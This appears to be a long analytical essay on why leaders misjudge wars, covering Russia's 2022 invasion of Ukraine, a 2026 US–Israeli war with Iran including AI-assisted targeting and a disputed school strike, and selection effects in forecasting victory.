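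Secrecy left the attacking troops unprepared. Most units received their orders only a day before the invasion. They lacked fuel, food and ammunition, and some had maps so old that whole towns were missing. Many soldiers drove into Ukrainian towns in road columns with their weapons unloaded. Helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv, to prepare to capture the capital, but Ukrainian artillery and a counter-attack drove them off. By the third day Russian commanders could see that the plan had gone seriously wrong. They took weeks to regain control of their units, and by then Ukraine had mobilised.

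The siege of Mariupol, a port in the south-east, suggests how much Russia's expectations affected its army's performance. The Russians had anticipated fierce resistance there, and they fought better than they did where they had not expected a battle. They used heavy artillery and specially formed assault groups, adapted quickly, and eventually took the city. The comparison is imperfect, because Mariupol was surrounded and far from Ukrainian help.

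Russia's choice of targets is good evidence that its leaders sincerely expected a short war. For the first weeks its forces mostly spared power stations, railways and mobile networks, because they expected to need them for the occupation. The Ukrainians used this infrastructure to organise their defence. FSB officers also made private arrangements that would have had no value as propaganda. *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed* (Miller and Belton, 2023) reports, from intercepted messages, that on 18 February one officer asked for the address of an informant's flat in Kyiv, apparently to live in.

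### How an autocrat's information goes wrong

An autocrat's power to ruin the people who inform him affects what they tell him. If he appoints officials for their loyalty, fewer of them will know enough to notice a mistake. If he punishes officials for bad news, those who do notice a mistake will soften their reports or keep quiet. And if he sees few other people, he cannot check what his officials say.

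Small distortions also add up on the way to the top. Suppose that a force is at 50 per cent of full readiness, and that each of five levels of command raises the figure by a tenth before passing it on:

50 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 81

The leader reads 81 per cent, although nobody has told more than a small lie. He could correct the figure if he knew how much each level exaggerated, but he has no honest figure to compare it with.

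In November 2021 William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow to warn Putin against an invasion but could speak to him only by telephone. Putin had seen few people in person since the start of the Covid pandemic. He also kept the plan to a very small group. Some deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of it only days before the invasion, too late to point out its military faults. Two Russian sources interviewed for an account in the Taipei Times said that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had not known about it either.

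The evidence that officials feared to bring bad news is more indirect. On 21 February Putin called his security council before television cameras and made each member declare support for recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered through a confused answer, and Putin laughed at him. A Russian insider claimed that Naryshkin had information about Ukraine that contradicted what others were saying, but if he did, he did not use it. No official is known to have gone to prison for an accurate report on Ukraine, whereas an Iraqi brigadier was imprisoned for praising American tanks. The risk of punishment in Russia is therefore inferred from how frightened people looked.

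The claim that Putin appointed officials for their loyalty is also mostly an inference. About six months into the war, he was not believed to have punished any of his intelligence chiefs for their mistakes. This could be because he valued loyalty above accuracy, or because he did not want to admit that the invasion had failed.

What the FSB told Putin is uncertain too. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, its surveys showed that Ukrainians were apathetic and distrusted their leaders, but Miller and Belton describe polls for the FSB in which many Ukrainians were ready to resist. Both accounts could be true, since people who distrust their president may still fight an invader. Western and Ukrainian officials say the FSB nevertheless kept telling the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops. The officials do not know whether FSB analysts misunderstood the polls or were afraid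 to report the results.

Putin was partly to blame for the bad information he received. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Ukrainians and Russians belonged together, and that month the FSB began planning the occupation. Watling and colleagues conclude that the intelligence services were ordered to make an occupation possible by a certain date and were not asked whether it would work. Anyone who voiced doubts would have been contradicting the president's published opinion.

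Russia's leadership did hear some unwelcome advice. Senior intelligence officials recommended waiting until the summer because their agents had not yet destabilised Ukraine, but Moscow went ahead. After the cameras left the meeting on 21 February, Dmitry Kozak, Putin's main negotiator on Ukraine, reportedly told him that an invasion would be a disaster. The story comes from a source close to Kozak, who had an obvious interest in telling it. If it is true, Putin, like George W. Bush, heard a warning and gave it too little weight.

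Putin may still be avoiding such warnings. In August 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, visited Moscow to argue that Russia's position was deteriorating and that it should make peace. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026), Putin had set aside time to see him but changed his mind after learning what he had come to say. That report relies on a single anonymous source, and Putin may have had diplomatic reasons to refuse the meeting.

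### What outsiders expected

On 2 and 3 February 2022 General Mark Milley, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress in private that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. He thought the attack might kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers, according to Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. By "could", Milley may have meant only that this was a bad case, but Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, later confirmed that her colleagues had expected the Russians to take Kyiv in a couple of weeks.

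American policy fits the expectation that Russia would win. When Ukraine's defence minister asked for more and better weapons in November 2021, the Pentagon refused. The minister compared Ukraine to a neighbour with days to live, whom people pity but do not buy expensive medicine for. Washington and London planned to support a partisan movement after a Russian victory.

Independent forecasters also expected Kyiv to fall. On the website Metaculus, where volunteers put probabilities on future events, the estimated chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April reached 90 per cent on the first day of the war. It was 69 per cent four days later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), and 14 per cent by 14 March. Because Kyiv did not fall, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.48 and 0.02, where 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is the worst possible. The forecasters may have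 been unlucky rather than badly calibrated. They had nothing to gain from praising Russia, and they corrected their estimate within three weeks.

In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2024 report written with Eliot Cohen, O'Brien argues that experts grossly overestimated Russia and were remarkably certain of their assessments. They were therefore overprecise as well as wrong. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replies that wars are inherently hard to predict. That is a good reason to forgive wrong forecasts, but also to avoid making confident ones.

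The forecasts that Kyiv would fall may have been reasonable, even though it did not. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think that the Russian plan could have succeeded with competent execution and came closer than most people realise. Western analysts had also forecast a different kind of attack, in which Russia would first destroy Ukraine's railways and communications and then advance ready to fight. Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, attributes about half of the error to analysts misjudging the two armies and half to Russia not attacking as they had expected.

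### Which errors were Russia's own

Other outsiders had judged the military balance more accurately. French, German and Polish intelligence officials thought that Russia had far too few troops to occupy Ukraine. The Poles saw that the units in Belarus consisted mostly of new recruits, short of fuel and training. Ukrainian analysts considered the forces north of Kyiv too small to isolate and take the city. Nearly all of them wrongly concluded that, since the plan could not work, Putin would not try it. Piotr Krawczyk, who led Poland's foreign intelligence agency, had assumed that Russia's spies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his army.

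The Americans and British correctly predicted the invasion because they knew Russia's plans in detail, but the same knowledge misled them about Russia's strength. Officials admitted afterwards that they had relied too much on Russia's own estimates. In the earlier example, a foreign agency that intercepts the final report also reads 81 per cent. An outsider with no wish to flatter Russia can still repeat a figure that Russian officers inflated to please their superiors. The fact that Moscow and Washington agreed about Russia's strength is therefore weaker evidence of an honest, independent mistake than it first appears.

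| Russian expectation | Did outsiders share it? |
|---|---|
| The army would take Kyiv within days or weeks | American and British officials did. French, German and Polish services doubted it. |
| President Volodymyr Zelensky would flee, or die | Washington thought so too. |
| Foreign help would come too late to matter | Partly. Burns warned Putin of severe consequences, but many experts thought military aid would be useless. |
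| Most Ukrainians would accept an occupation | Mostly not. Washington and London expected a partisan war. |
| The army need not prepare for heavy fighting | No. Western and Ukrainian analysts expected a conventional offensive. |

Outsiders shared Russia's errors mainly about the opening battle, and seldom about what would follow it. The same division appeared in Iraq in 2003, and it resembles the difference between an enemy's capacity to fight and its will to do so. Self-serving bias is a better explanation for the errors in the last two rows of the table, which almost no one outside Moscow made. Even for those errors, an inflated view of the Russian army may have mattered less than Putin's belief that Ukrainians were really Russians, which he could have held without overrating himself.

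In *The War Puzzle Revisited*, Johnson (2023) attributes the invasion to two biases. Russia exaggerated the threat to its security, because people give too much weight to bad news about others. It also overrated its own strength and control over events, and so believed it could remove the threat by force. Johnson mentions that many outsiders also expected a quick Russian victory, but does not discuss what this means for his argument.

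If states exaggerate threats, as his theory holds, Americans might have overrated the Russian army out of fear while Russians overrated it out of pride. But this makes the theory hard to test, because it can explain why anyone overestimated Russia. The theory also fits Ukraine badly, since Zelensky spent months dismissing the danger even though his country faced the most of it. He had a reason to sound calm, because he feared that panic would wreck the economy. But he also secretly sent an official to tell European leaders that the war scare was false, and he did not give his army permission to prepare.

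### The 2023 counteroffensive

A year later, many of Ukraine's Western supporters made the opposite mistake and expected too much of its army. After recapturing large areas around Kharkiv and Kherson in autumn 2022, Ukraine launched a counteroffensive in the south in June 2023 with brigades that NATO countries had trained and equipped. Its supporters hoped the troops would reach the Sea of Azov and cut Russia's land route to Crimea, but they never came close to the sea.

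Western governments had helped to build the force for Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, so they had a larger stake in its success than in Ukraine's defence in February 2022, and a self-serving bias may have raised their hopes. But they had also just watched Ukraine do better than almost everyone expected. They may simply have given too much weight to the results of 2022, when the Russians had not yet had months to lay minefields and dig trenches.

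## The war with Iran that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air, killing its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. President Donald Trump at first forecast a war of four to five weeks, according to Arab News' *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026). In early December the same regime still ruled Iran, the two sides had no peace agreement, and tankers were still coming under attack in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow waterway out of the Persian Gulf.

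Trump attacked Iran eight weeks after an almost perfect American raid in Venezuela, so he had a recent success in mind, as Ukraine's supporters did in 2023. American forces used AI to help strike targets very quickly, and some critics think this speed misled their leaders.

### The decision, from 11 to 27 February

The fullest account of the decision is *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*, a New York Times article republished in The Irish Times. It is based on anonymous interviews for a book about Trump, and the White House declined to comment. Advisers who spoke after the war began may have made their earlier doubts sound clearer than they were.

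On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave Trump a secret presentation at the White House. The head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, appeared on a screen behind him. The Israelis made several forecasts:

- A joint campaign could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks.
- The regime would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz.
- Iran was very unlikely to strike American interests in neighbouring countries.
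- Street protests would start again with Mossad's help, and intense bombing could allow the opposition to overthrow the regime. Kurdish fighters might also invade from Iraq.

When the Americans asked about risks, Netanyahu said that waiting was riskier, because Iran would build more missiles and protect its nuclear programme better. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me." Japanese planners had made much the same argument about waiting in 1941.

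American intelligence analysts worked overnight to check these claims. They divided the Israeli plan into four aims: killing Khamenei, crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, a popular uprising, and a new secular government. On 12 February they told Trump's advisers that the first two were achievable and that the other two were detached from reality. CIA director John Ratcliffe told Trump that the Israeli scenarios for regime change were "farcical". He added that the regime might still fall, because wars are unpredictable, but that Trump should not consider this an achievable objective. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Israelis usually oversold their plans. Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem", and he remained interested in the first two aims.

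Over the following days Caine warned that a major campaign would use up American weapons, especially missile interceptors, and that he saw no quick way to replace them. He also said that securing the Strait of Hormuz would be enormously difficult. Trump thought Iran would capitulate before it could block the strait. Vice President JD Vance opposed the war more strongly than anyone else in Trump's inner circle. He told associates that nobody could predict how Iran would retaliate once the regime's survival was at stake.

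Trump held a last meeting on 26 February. His negotiators had told him that they could probably reach some agreement with Iran but would need months. American and Israeli intelligence had learned that Khamenei would soon meet other leaders above ground, where an air strike could kill them. Trump asked everyone at the table for an opinion, as Kennedy had done before the Bay of Pigs. Vance called the war a bad idea but promised his support. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, advised against fighting for regime change but said that the United States could destroy the missile programme. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary and the war's strongest supporter in the cabinet, argued that they would have to deal with Iran eventually. Caine listed the risks and gave no opinion. Trump said, "I think we need to do it," and sent the order the next afternoon.

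### What the advisers' warnings covered

The National Intelligence Council, whose analysts had predicted many of the difficulties of occupying Iraq, gave a separate warning. Price and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*, cite two unnamed people who described a classified assessment that the council finished in February. The council concluded that neither limited air strikes nor a long campaign was likely to produce a new government, even if the attackers killed Iran's leaders. It found no strong or united opposition ready to take over, and it expected Iran's establishment to try to preserve continuity. On 8 March Iran announced that senior clerics had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Price and Jalonick published their article the next day, before anyone knew that the war would end in stalemate, so their sources had less opportunity for hindsight than people who spoke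 later.

It isn't clear whether Trump read the council's assessment, but Ratcliffe had already told him that regime change was unlikely, and Trump decided to fight for other aims. The regime's survival is therefore weak evidence that he was overconfident.

He himself forecast that Iran's existing leaders would soon give in. The council's conclusions, as Price and Jalonick report them, do not directly contradict this, since a government can survive by making concessions. Vance's warning was more relevant. A regime whose enemies have just killed its leader has less reason to hold back, and may also doubt that concessions would save it.

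Trump's advisers were partly wrong too. The analysts thought that the United States could cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, and Rubio thought it could destroy the missile programme. "Achievable" does not mean "likely", so Trump had to guess the odds, as Kennedy did when the Joint Chiefs gave him a "fair chance" in 1961. But the advisers who rejected Israeli hopes of an uprising seem to have been much less sceptical about what bombing could do to Iran's armed forces. Their error had no obvious connection with Trump's personality.

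Deference explains the group's discussions better than the simplest version of groupthink does, since Vance dissented openly and Caine described the main dangers. Like the Joint Chiefs before the Bay of Pigs, Caine thought it was not his role to tell the president what to do. According to one person familiar with the conversations, Caine would warn about one part of the operation and then remark that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs. He meant these as separate points, but Trump seemed to think the second cancelled out the first.

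The secrecy also kept out officials who might have contributed. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, did not attend the final meeting, and the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage a loss of Gulf oil, were absent too. The secretaries' absence suggests that Trump did not expect an oil crisis, although he also wanted to prevent leaks.

### Venezuela and the expectation of a quick war

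Trump went into the war after two recent military successes. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, and Iran responded only mildly. On 3 January 2026 American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. According to the Irish Times, the raid especially emboldened Trump, and Iran's restraint in June reinforced his belief that a new war would be quick.

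The raid showed that American forces could seize one man in a night, but it was poor evidence about whether Iran's government would give in under bombing. Iran's restraint in June was more relevant, but the American strikes that month had targeted nuclear sites, while those in February would target the country's leaders.

Some increase in confidence was still reasonable. Suppose Trump began by thinking it equally likely that Iran would or would not give in within weeks of a major attack. Suppose also that the Venezuelan raid had a 90 per cent chance of going well if American power was great enough to make Iran give in, and 80 per cent if it was not. For Iran's mild response in June, the two figures might be 90 and 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the raid alone would raise the chance of a quick Iranian surrender from 50 to 53 per cent. Both events together would raise it to:

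(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.67

The inputs are invented, but a president given figures like these would still see a one-in-three chance of a longer war and would prepare for it.

Trump seems to have been surer than that. A couple of weeks before the war, the commentator Tucker Carlson told him he was worried about it. Trump said it was going to be okay, and when Carlson asked how he knew, he answered, "Because it always is." He may only have wanted to calm a friend. Taken literally, though, he was concluding from past successes that he could not fail. His advisers reasoned in a similar way. They had seen him take great risks and succeed, and this made them readier to defer to him.

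### The forecasts and what happened

| Forecast | What American advisers thought | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes could kill Khamenei | Analysts agreed | Killed on the first day |
| The missile programme could be destroyed in a few weeks | Analysts and Rubio thought the aim achievable | The biggest plants are out of action, but perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 missiles remain |
| Iran could not block the Strait of Hormuz | Caine and Vance warned that it might | Severe disruption, and continuing attacks on tankers |
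| Iran was unlikely to hit American interests nearby | Vance thought retaliation unpredictable | Attacks on American bases from the first day |
| Protests and bombing could topple the regime | Analysts rejected this | Khamenei's son succeeded him |
| The war would be quick | Vance thought it could go in unpredictable directions | No settlement after 40 weeks |

How wrong Trump was about the war's length depends on what counts as its end. *Timeline* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, dates the first ceasefire to 8 April, 39 days (about five and a half weeks) after the war began. If Trump meant the main bombing campaign, his forecast was almost right.

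But the ceasefire did not resolve the conflict. The United States announced a naval blockade on 12 April. The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) reports that in mid-June, 15 weeks into the war, Trump announced he had signed a document formally ending it. The document began 60 days of talks on a final agreement. American forces struck Iran again on 26 June and hit 80 targets on 8 July. Iran responded by attacking 85 American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, by Xinhua's count. Trump declared the ceasefire over. The deadline for a final agreement passed in August, and the United States turned to economic pressure.

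The Israeli forecast of little retaliation proved wrong within hours, when Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases on 28 February. The deadliest attack on American soldiers, a drone strike in Kuwait, killed six. Despite Trump's optimism, retaliation across the region was not hard to foresee, since American bases lay within easy range of Iran.

The forecast about Hormuz failed almost as quickly. On 3 March an Iranian naval commander said Iran fully controlled the strait, and the resulting loss of oil supplies became the largest in the world market's history, according to The Irish Times. Sources disagree about how much traffic now gets through. American commanders said on 4 December that they had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, whereas *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article by O'Connor (2026), describes only a few tankers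 braving an effectively blockaded strait. The American count comes from a party to the war, but it is specific and suggests Iran's control is far from complete. Iran can still make the passage dangerous and costly. Associated Press' *Iran war enters sixth month as Donald Trump's goals keep shifting* notes that reopening the strait, which was open before the war, has become a central American aim.

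The results for the missile programme are mixed. Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, reports that Iran's biggest missile plants are still out of action. Unnamed American officials estimate that Iran has 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles left, though the American intelligence is low-confidence. An unnamed Western official says Iran is building up to 50 a month, about half its prewar rate. Another estimate, in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*, is that 1,700 or more missiles remain.

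Even 1,500 missiles would be more than half of what Iran had before the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. At 50 a month, Iran would have built only about 350 in the seven months after the April ceasefire, so at least 1,150 of the 1,500 would be older missiles that survived the bombing. If the estimates are roughly right, the campaign damaged the factories much more than the stockpile. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, stresses the industry's continuing difficulties, and Iran may run short of parts it stored before the war. That would be a military gain, but a slower and smaller one than Netanyahu had promised.

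### The administration's claims of success

American officials have described the war as a success almost throughout. In April Hegseth said American strikes had "finished completely destroying Iran's defense-industrial base" and Iran could no longer build missiles. In August the White House press secretary said the fighting had devastated Iran's military (Ben Ari, 2026, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*). Trump has also said the United States was "achieving a very big victory" (CBS News, *Iran War Updates*, headline).

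On 3 December, Trump wrote that the United States had won the war in Venezuela in a day and was "kicking the hell out of Iran" with the best blockade in naval history, according to CBS News' *Live Updates* for that day. He added that he could end the war very quickly. The next day, Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, and the American channel NewsNation reported that Trump thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December.

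These statements are poor evidence of what Trump and his officials privately believe. A president who is trying to force concessions from an enemy, and whose party faces elections, has good reasons to claim he is winning. His actions suggest more caution. By late August Rubio had told allies that new American attacks were unlikely for the time being. In *Six consequences after six months of war in Iran*, Lewis, Hunnicutt and colleagues (2026) interpret this as apparent recognition that more strikes would not force concessions. In November officials said the recovery of Iran's forces had affected Trump's thinking about whether to attack again.

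Exaggerated claims can still cause trouble later. After the strikes of June 2025, the administration insisted for eight months that it had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. At the meeting on 26 February, Trump's communications director, Steven Cheung, asked how they would explain that claim if they went to war over the same programme. Officials who keep repeating such a claim may also come to believe it, as Saddam Hussein apparently did after he declared his 1991 defeat a victory. There is no direct evidence that this happened to Trump.

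### What AI did in the war

In January 2026 Hegseth promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. In March, less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

The best-known of these tools is the Maven Smart System, built on software from the American company Palantir. It uses AI to combine intelligence from many sources and help officers choose and manage targets. O'Connor reports that with Maven's help the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That averages roughly 400 a day after the first day.

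Besides Maven, the United States used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran, according to a statement by the Trump administration in June (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*). The administration was defending one of Musk's data centres in a federal lawsuit at the time, so it had a reason to stress the data centre's military value.

Analysts and officials agree that AI made targeting faster. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts this and considers when human analysts should question a machine's recommendations. It is harder to say how much faster targeting became. Planners can prepare first-day targets weeks in advance, so the later pace may be better evidence of Maven's effect than the famous first-day figure of 1,000. Neither figure shows how many targets the same forces would have struck without AI.

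Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor that commanders mainly use such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether striking more targets faster leads to victory. In his view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and the war then surprised them.

Success requires both winning the battles and making the enemy give up. Suppose AI raises the chance of winning the battles from 80 to 95 per cent, while the chance that the enemy then gives up stays at 20 per cent. The chance of success rises only from 16 to 19 per cent. A leader who judges progress by the number of targets destroyed will see the large improvement and may miss how little it raises the chance of success.

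Events in the summer fit Feldstein's argument. In July Cooper told the White House that American forces had mostly run out of targets in Iran, according to unnamed sources in an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Iran was still attacking American bases that month. The American players in a SIGMA war game had the same problem in 1964.

The comparison also counts against blaming AI for the confusion. O'Connor points out that General Curtis LeMay in the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld in Afghanistan also ran short of targets before they had won. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time aided by AI. On this view, AI let commanders repeat an old mistake faster. AI could also make the mistake more tempting, since impressive numbers arrive sooner, but Feldstein offers expert judgement, not a record of how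 leaders measured their progress. Trump's turn to blockade and sanctions suggests that he at least stopped treating bombing as sufficient.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to press reports, American officials confirm that the United States was involved and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

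How much AI contributed to the error is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

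An out-of-date record can mislead people with or without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often begin with a false assumption that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed them up if it only copies what militaries already do. If one target in 1,000 were a mistake of this kind, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include 13 such mistakes, and faster targeting would leave less time to find them.

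Lewis thinks the most important safeguard is checking the results afterwards. Without that, a military cannot tell whether its tools make its judgements better or worse.

### Whether AI made leaders more willing to fight

AI sped up the targeting, but this does not show that it made Trump or his advisers more willing to start the war. O'Connor writes that the administration put unprecedented faith in automated systems when Trump gave the order, but he cites no official or document. Hegseth's promise in January shows that he expected much of AI, and he was the war's strongest supporter in the cabinet. But he may have had other reasons to favour the war, and at the final meeting he said only that they would have to deal with Iran sooner or later. Cooper praised AI after the war had begun.

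The Irish Times' long account of the decision traces Trump's confidence to Netanyahu's presentation, Iran's weak response in June 2025, the raid in Venezuela and his general faith in American forces. It does not mention AI. The causes it lists are enough to explain why he expected a quick war. These accounts contain no direct evidence that AI affected his willingness to fight.

AI could have influenced the decision without anyone in the room noticing. Hegseth told Trump that the armed forces could run the campaign in a certain time with a given level of forces. If his staff had assumed the pace of targeting that Maven allows, AI would have made the war look as if it would take less time and fewer forces. The estimate might have been accurate, since the main bombing lasted only a few weeks, but Trump could still have mistaken it for a forecast of when Iran would give in. The planning papers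 behind the estimate would show whether it depended on Maven, but not whether Trump would have rejected a slower campaign. His advisers thought he had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meeting.

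## Whether the cases show a bias, and whether the bias can pay

The leaders who attacked Iraq in 2003, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026 all got longer wars than they had expected. In *The War Puzzle Revisited*, Johnson argues that errors like these are signs of a systematic bias that leads states to overestimate their power. He cites Van Evera's conclusion that at least some false optimism about relative power came before every major war since 1740.

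That record does not by itself show that optimism causes war, because governments may be just as optimistic in the crises they settle. A list of wars also leaves out any misjudgement that kept the peace. Van Evera points out in *What Were They Thinking?* that a state may avoid war because it does not realise how insecure it is. He adds that false pessimism can also cause wars, if a state underrates its ability to defend itself. The German General Staff's fear of Russia before 1914 may be an example.

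### Two wars and two peaceful crises

In *Who dares wins*, Johnson compared four cases to find out whether leaders are more overconfident before wars than in other crises. The crisis of 1914 and American policy in Vietnam led to war, while the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not. He concluded that positive illusions had substantially influenced policy before the two wars, and that leaders had restrained them in the two peaceful crises.

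This design is better than studying wars alone, but four cases are very few. Someone who picked two of the four at random and called them overconfident would pick the two wars one time in six. Historians can also trace how leaders' beliefs affected their decisions, but the comparison still depends on classifying each case correctly, which is difficult for all four. The younger Moltke feared a long war in 1914, and many of Lyndon Johnson's advisers doubted that they could win in Vietnam. In 1962 the danger of nuclear war may have restrained Kennedy more than a realistic view of his own strength did.

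At Munich, Britain and France let Germany annex the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia that Hitler was threatening to take by force. Neville Chamberlain may have been realistic about Britain's ability to fight, but he was far too confident that he could keep the peace by negotiating. Eleven months later Germany invaded Poland, and Britain and France went to war. His confidence was an illusion of control, so Munich is an odd example of leaders keeping positive illusions in check. The peaceful outcome at Munich is also poor evidence about Hitler, since an attacker who is sure of winning can get what he wants without a war if his opponents give way.

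Johnson later drew a different lesson from Munich in his book *Strategic Instincts* (2020), which argues that biases can help leaders and presents Munich as a disaster that a bias might have prevented, according to Ethical Systems' *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?* The bias is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and neglect their circumstances. Chamberlain instead attributed Hitler's demands to Germany's grievances over the Treaty of Versailles, and so gave him the benefit of the doubt for too long. The two accounts of Munich are compatible, because a leader can be modest about his own strength and naive about an enemy. But if the peace of 1938 was a disaster, it is a poor example of the benefits of keeping illusions in check.

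The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had found in 40 years of research, and drew the broader conclusion that all of them favour hawks. In *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, Robin Hanson reports the journalist Matthew Continetti's objection that many biases also favour doves. A critique in American Heritage points out that evidence for such claims about war has to come from history, and gives cases where forecasters were too gloomy, including the 1991 Gulf War. A researcher who looks for examples mainly among failed wars will miss such cases.

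### How selection can make attackers look biased

In *The Strategist's Curse* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman offered an explanation that does not assume a general bias. Governments misjudge their chances in both directions, but those that overestimate them are more likely to attack. Historians who study only the resulting wars will therefore find that the attackers were too optimistic, a distortion known as a selection effect.

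Suppose many governments consider attacking a neighbour, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Their estimates of that chance are equally likely to be 30, 50 or 70 per cent, so the estimates are right on average. If governments attack only when they put their chance above 60 per cent, every attacker will have an estimate of 70 per cent. All the attackers will overestimate their chances by 20 points, although governments in general do not.

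The same thing happens to defenders. Suppose the neighbours make the same kinds of error independently, and give way only if they put their own chances at 30 per cent. Those that fight will put their chances at 60 per cent on average. In the wars that occur, the two sides' estimates will add up to 130 per cent on average, even though neither attackers nor defenders have a general bias.

Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overvalues an item tends to win it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that if people pick the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high. A government that compares several plans of attack therefore has this problem before it decides whether to fight. If three plans each have a true 50 per cent chance of success, with the same independent errors as before, the best-looking plan will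 seem to have a 63 per cent chance on average. There is a 70 per cent probability that at least one plan will seem to have a better than 60 per cent chance, compared with 33 per cent for a single plan. Asking for more alternatives, as Janis recommended, can make this error worse unless planners allow for it.

When a government wrongly expects to gain from a war, its error is also larger, on average, the more harm the war would do. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper on choosing between changes to AI systems, includes a calculation that applies equally well to war. Suppose that a war would leave a government worse off by 10, and that the government's estimates of the war's value are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 10. It will wrongly expect to gain about 16 per cent of the time, and will then overestimate the war's value by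 about 15 on average. If the war would leave it worse off by 20, it will make this mistake only 2 per cent of the time, but its average overestimate will be about 24.

Selection doesn't excuse these governments completely. A government that knows its estimates are unreliable should move them towards what usually happens, as the sensible quiz-takers in Moore and Healy's model do. Suppose the true chance of winning is equally likely to be 30, 50 or 70 per cent, and estimates are equally likely to be 20 points too low, correct or 20 points too high. An estimate of 70 is then as likely to come from a true chance of 50 as from one of 70, so the government should lower it to 60. An estimate of 90 can come only from a true chance of 70, so the government should lower it to 70.

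A government that trusts its estimates, and attacks when they are above 60 per cent, will expect to win 77 per cent of its wars but will win only 63 per cent. One that corrects its estimates will attack a third as often and will win 70 per cent of its wars, as it expects to.

The strategist's curse therefore affects only governments that are overprecise, meaning that they trust their estimates too much. Friedman found in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that security officials do trust their judgements too much. But a government can make this mistake without overrating its own country, so the selection effect is still a rival to Johnson's theory.

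A government should also learn from its opponent's behaviour, because an opponent that refuses to give way may know something that makes it confident. Game theorists disagree about whether mutual optimism could still lead fully rational governments to war. One possible route is a secret alliance. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent thinks, so the opponent may demand more than the state will accept. The opponent is wrong about its chances, but it may have used its evidence reasonably. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, whose research is discussed in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, concluded that mutual optimism of this kind is a plausible cause of conflict.

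### How often attackers win

If attackers overestimate their chances, they should win fewer wars than they expect. Researchers seldom know what attackers expected, but they have counted how often attackers won. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) summarises studies that include Wang and Ray's work on great-power wars since 1495. States that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and more than half since 1945.

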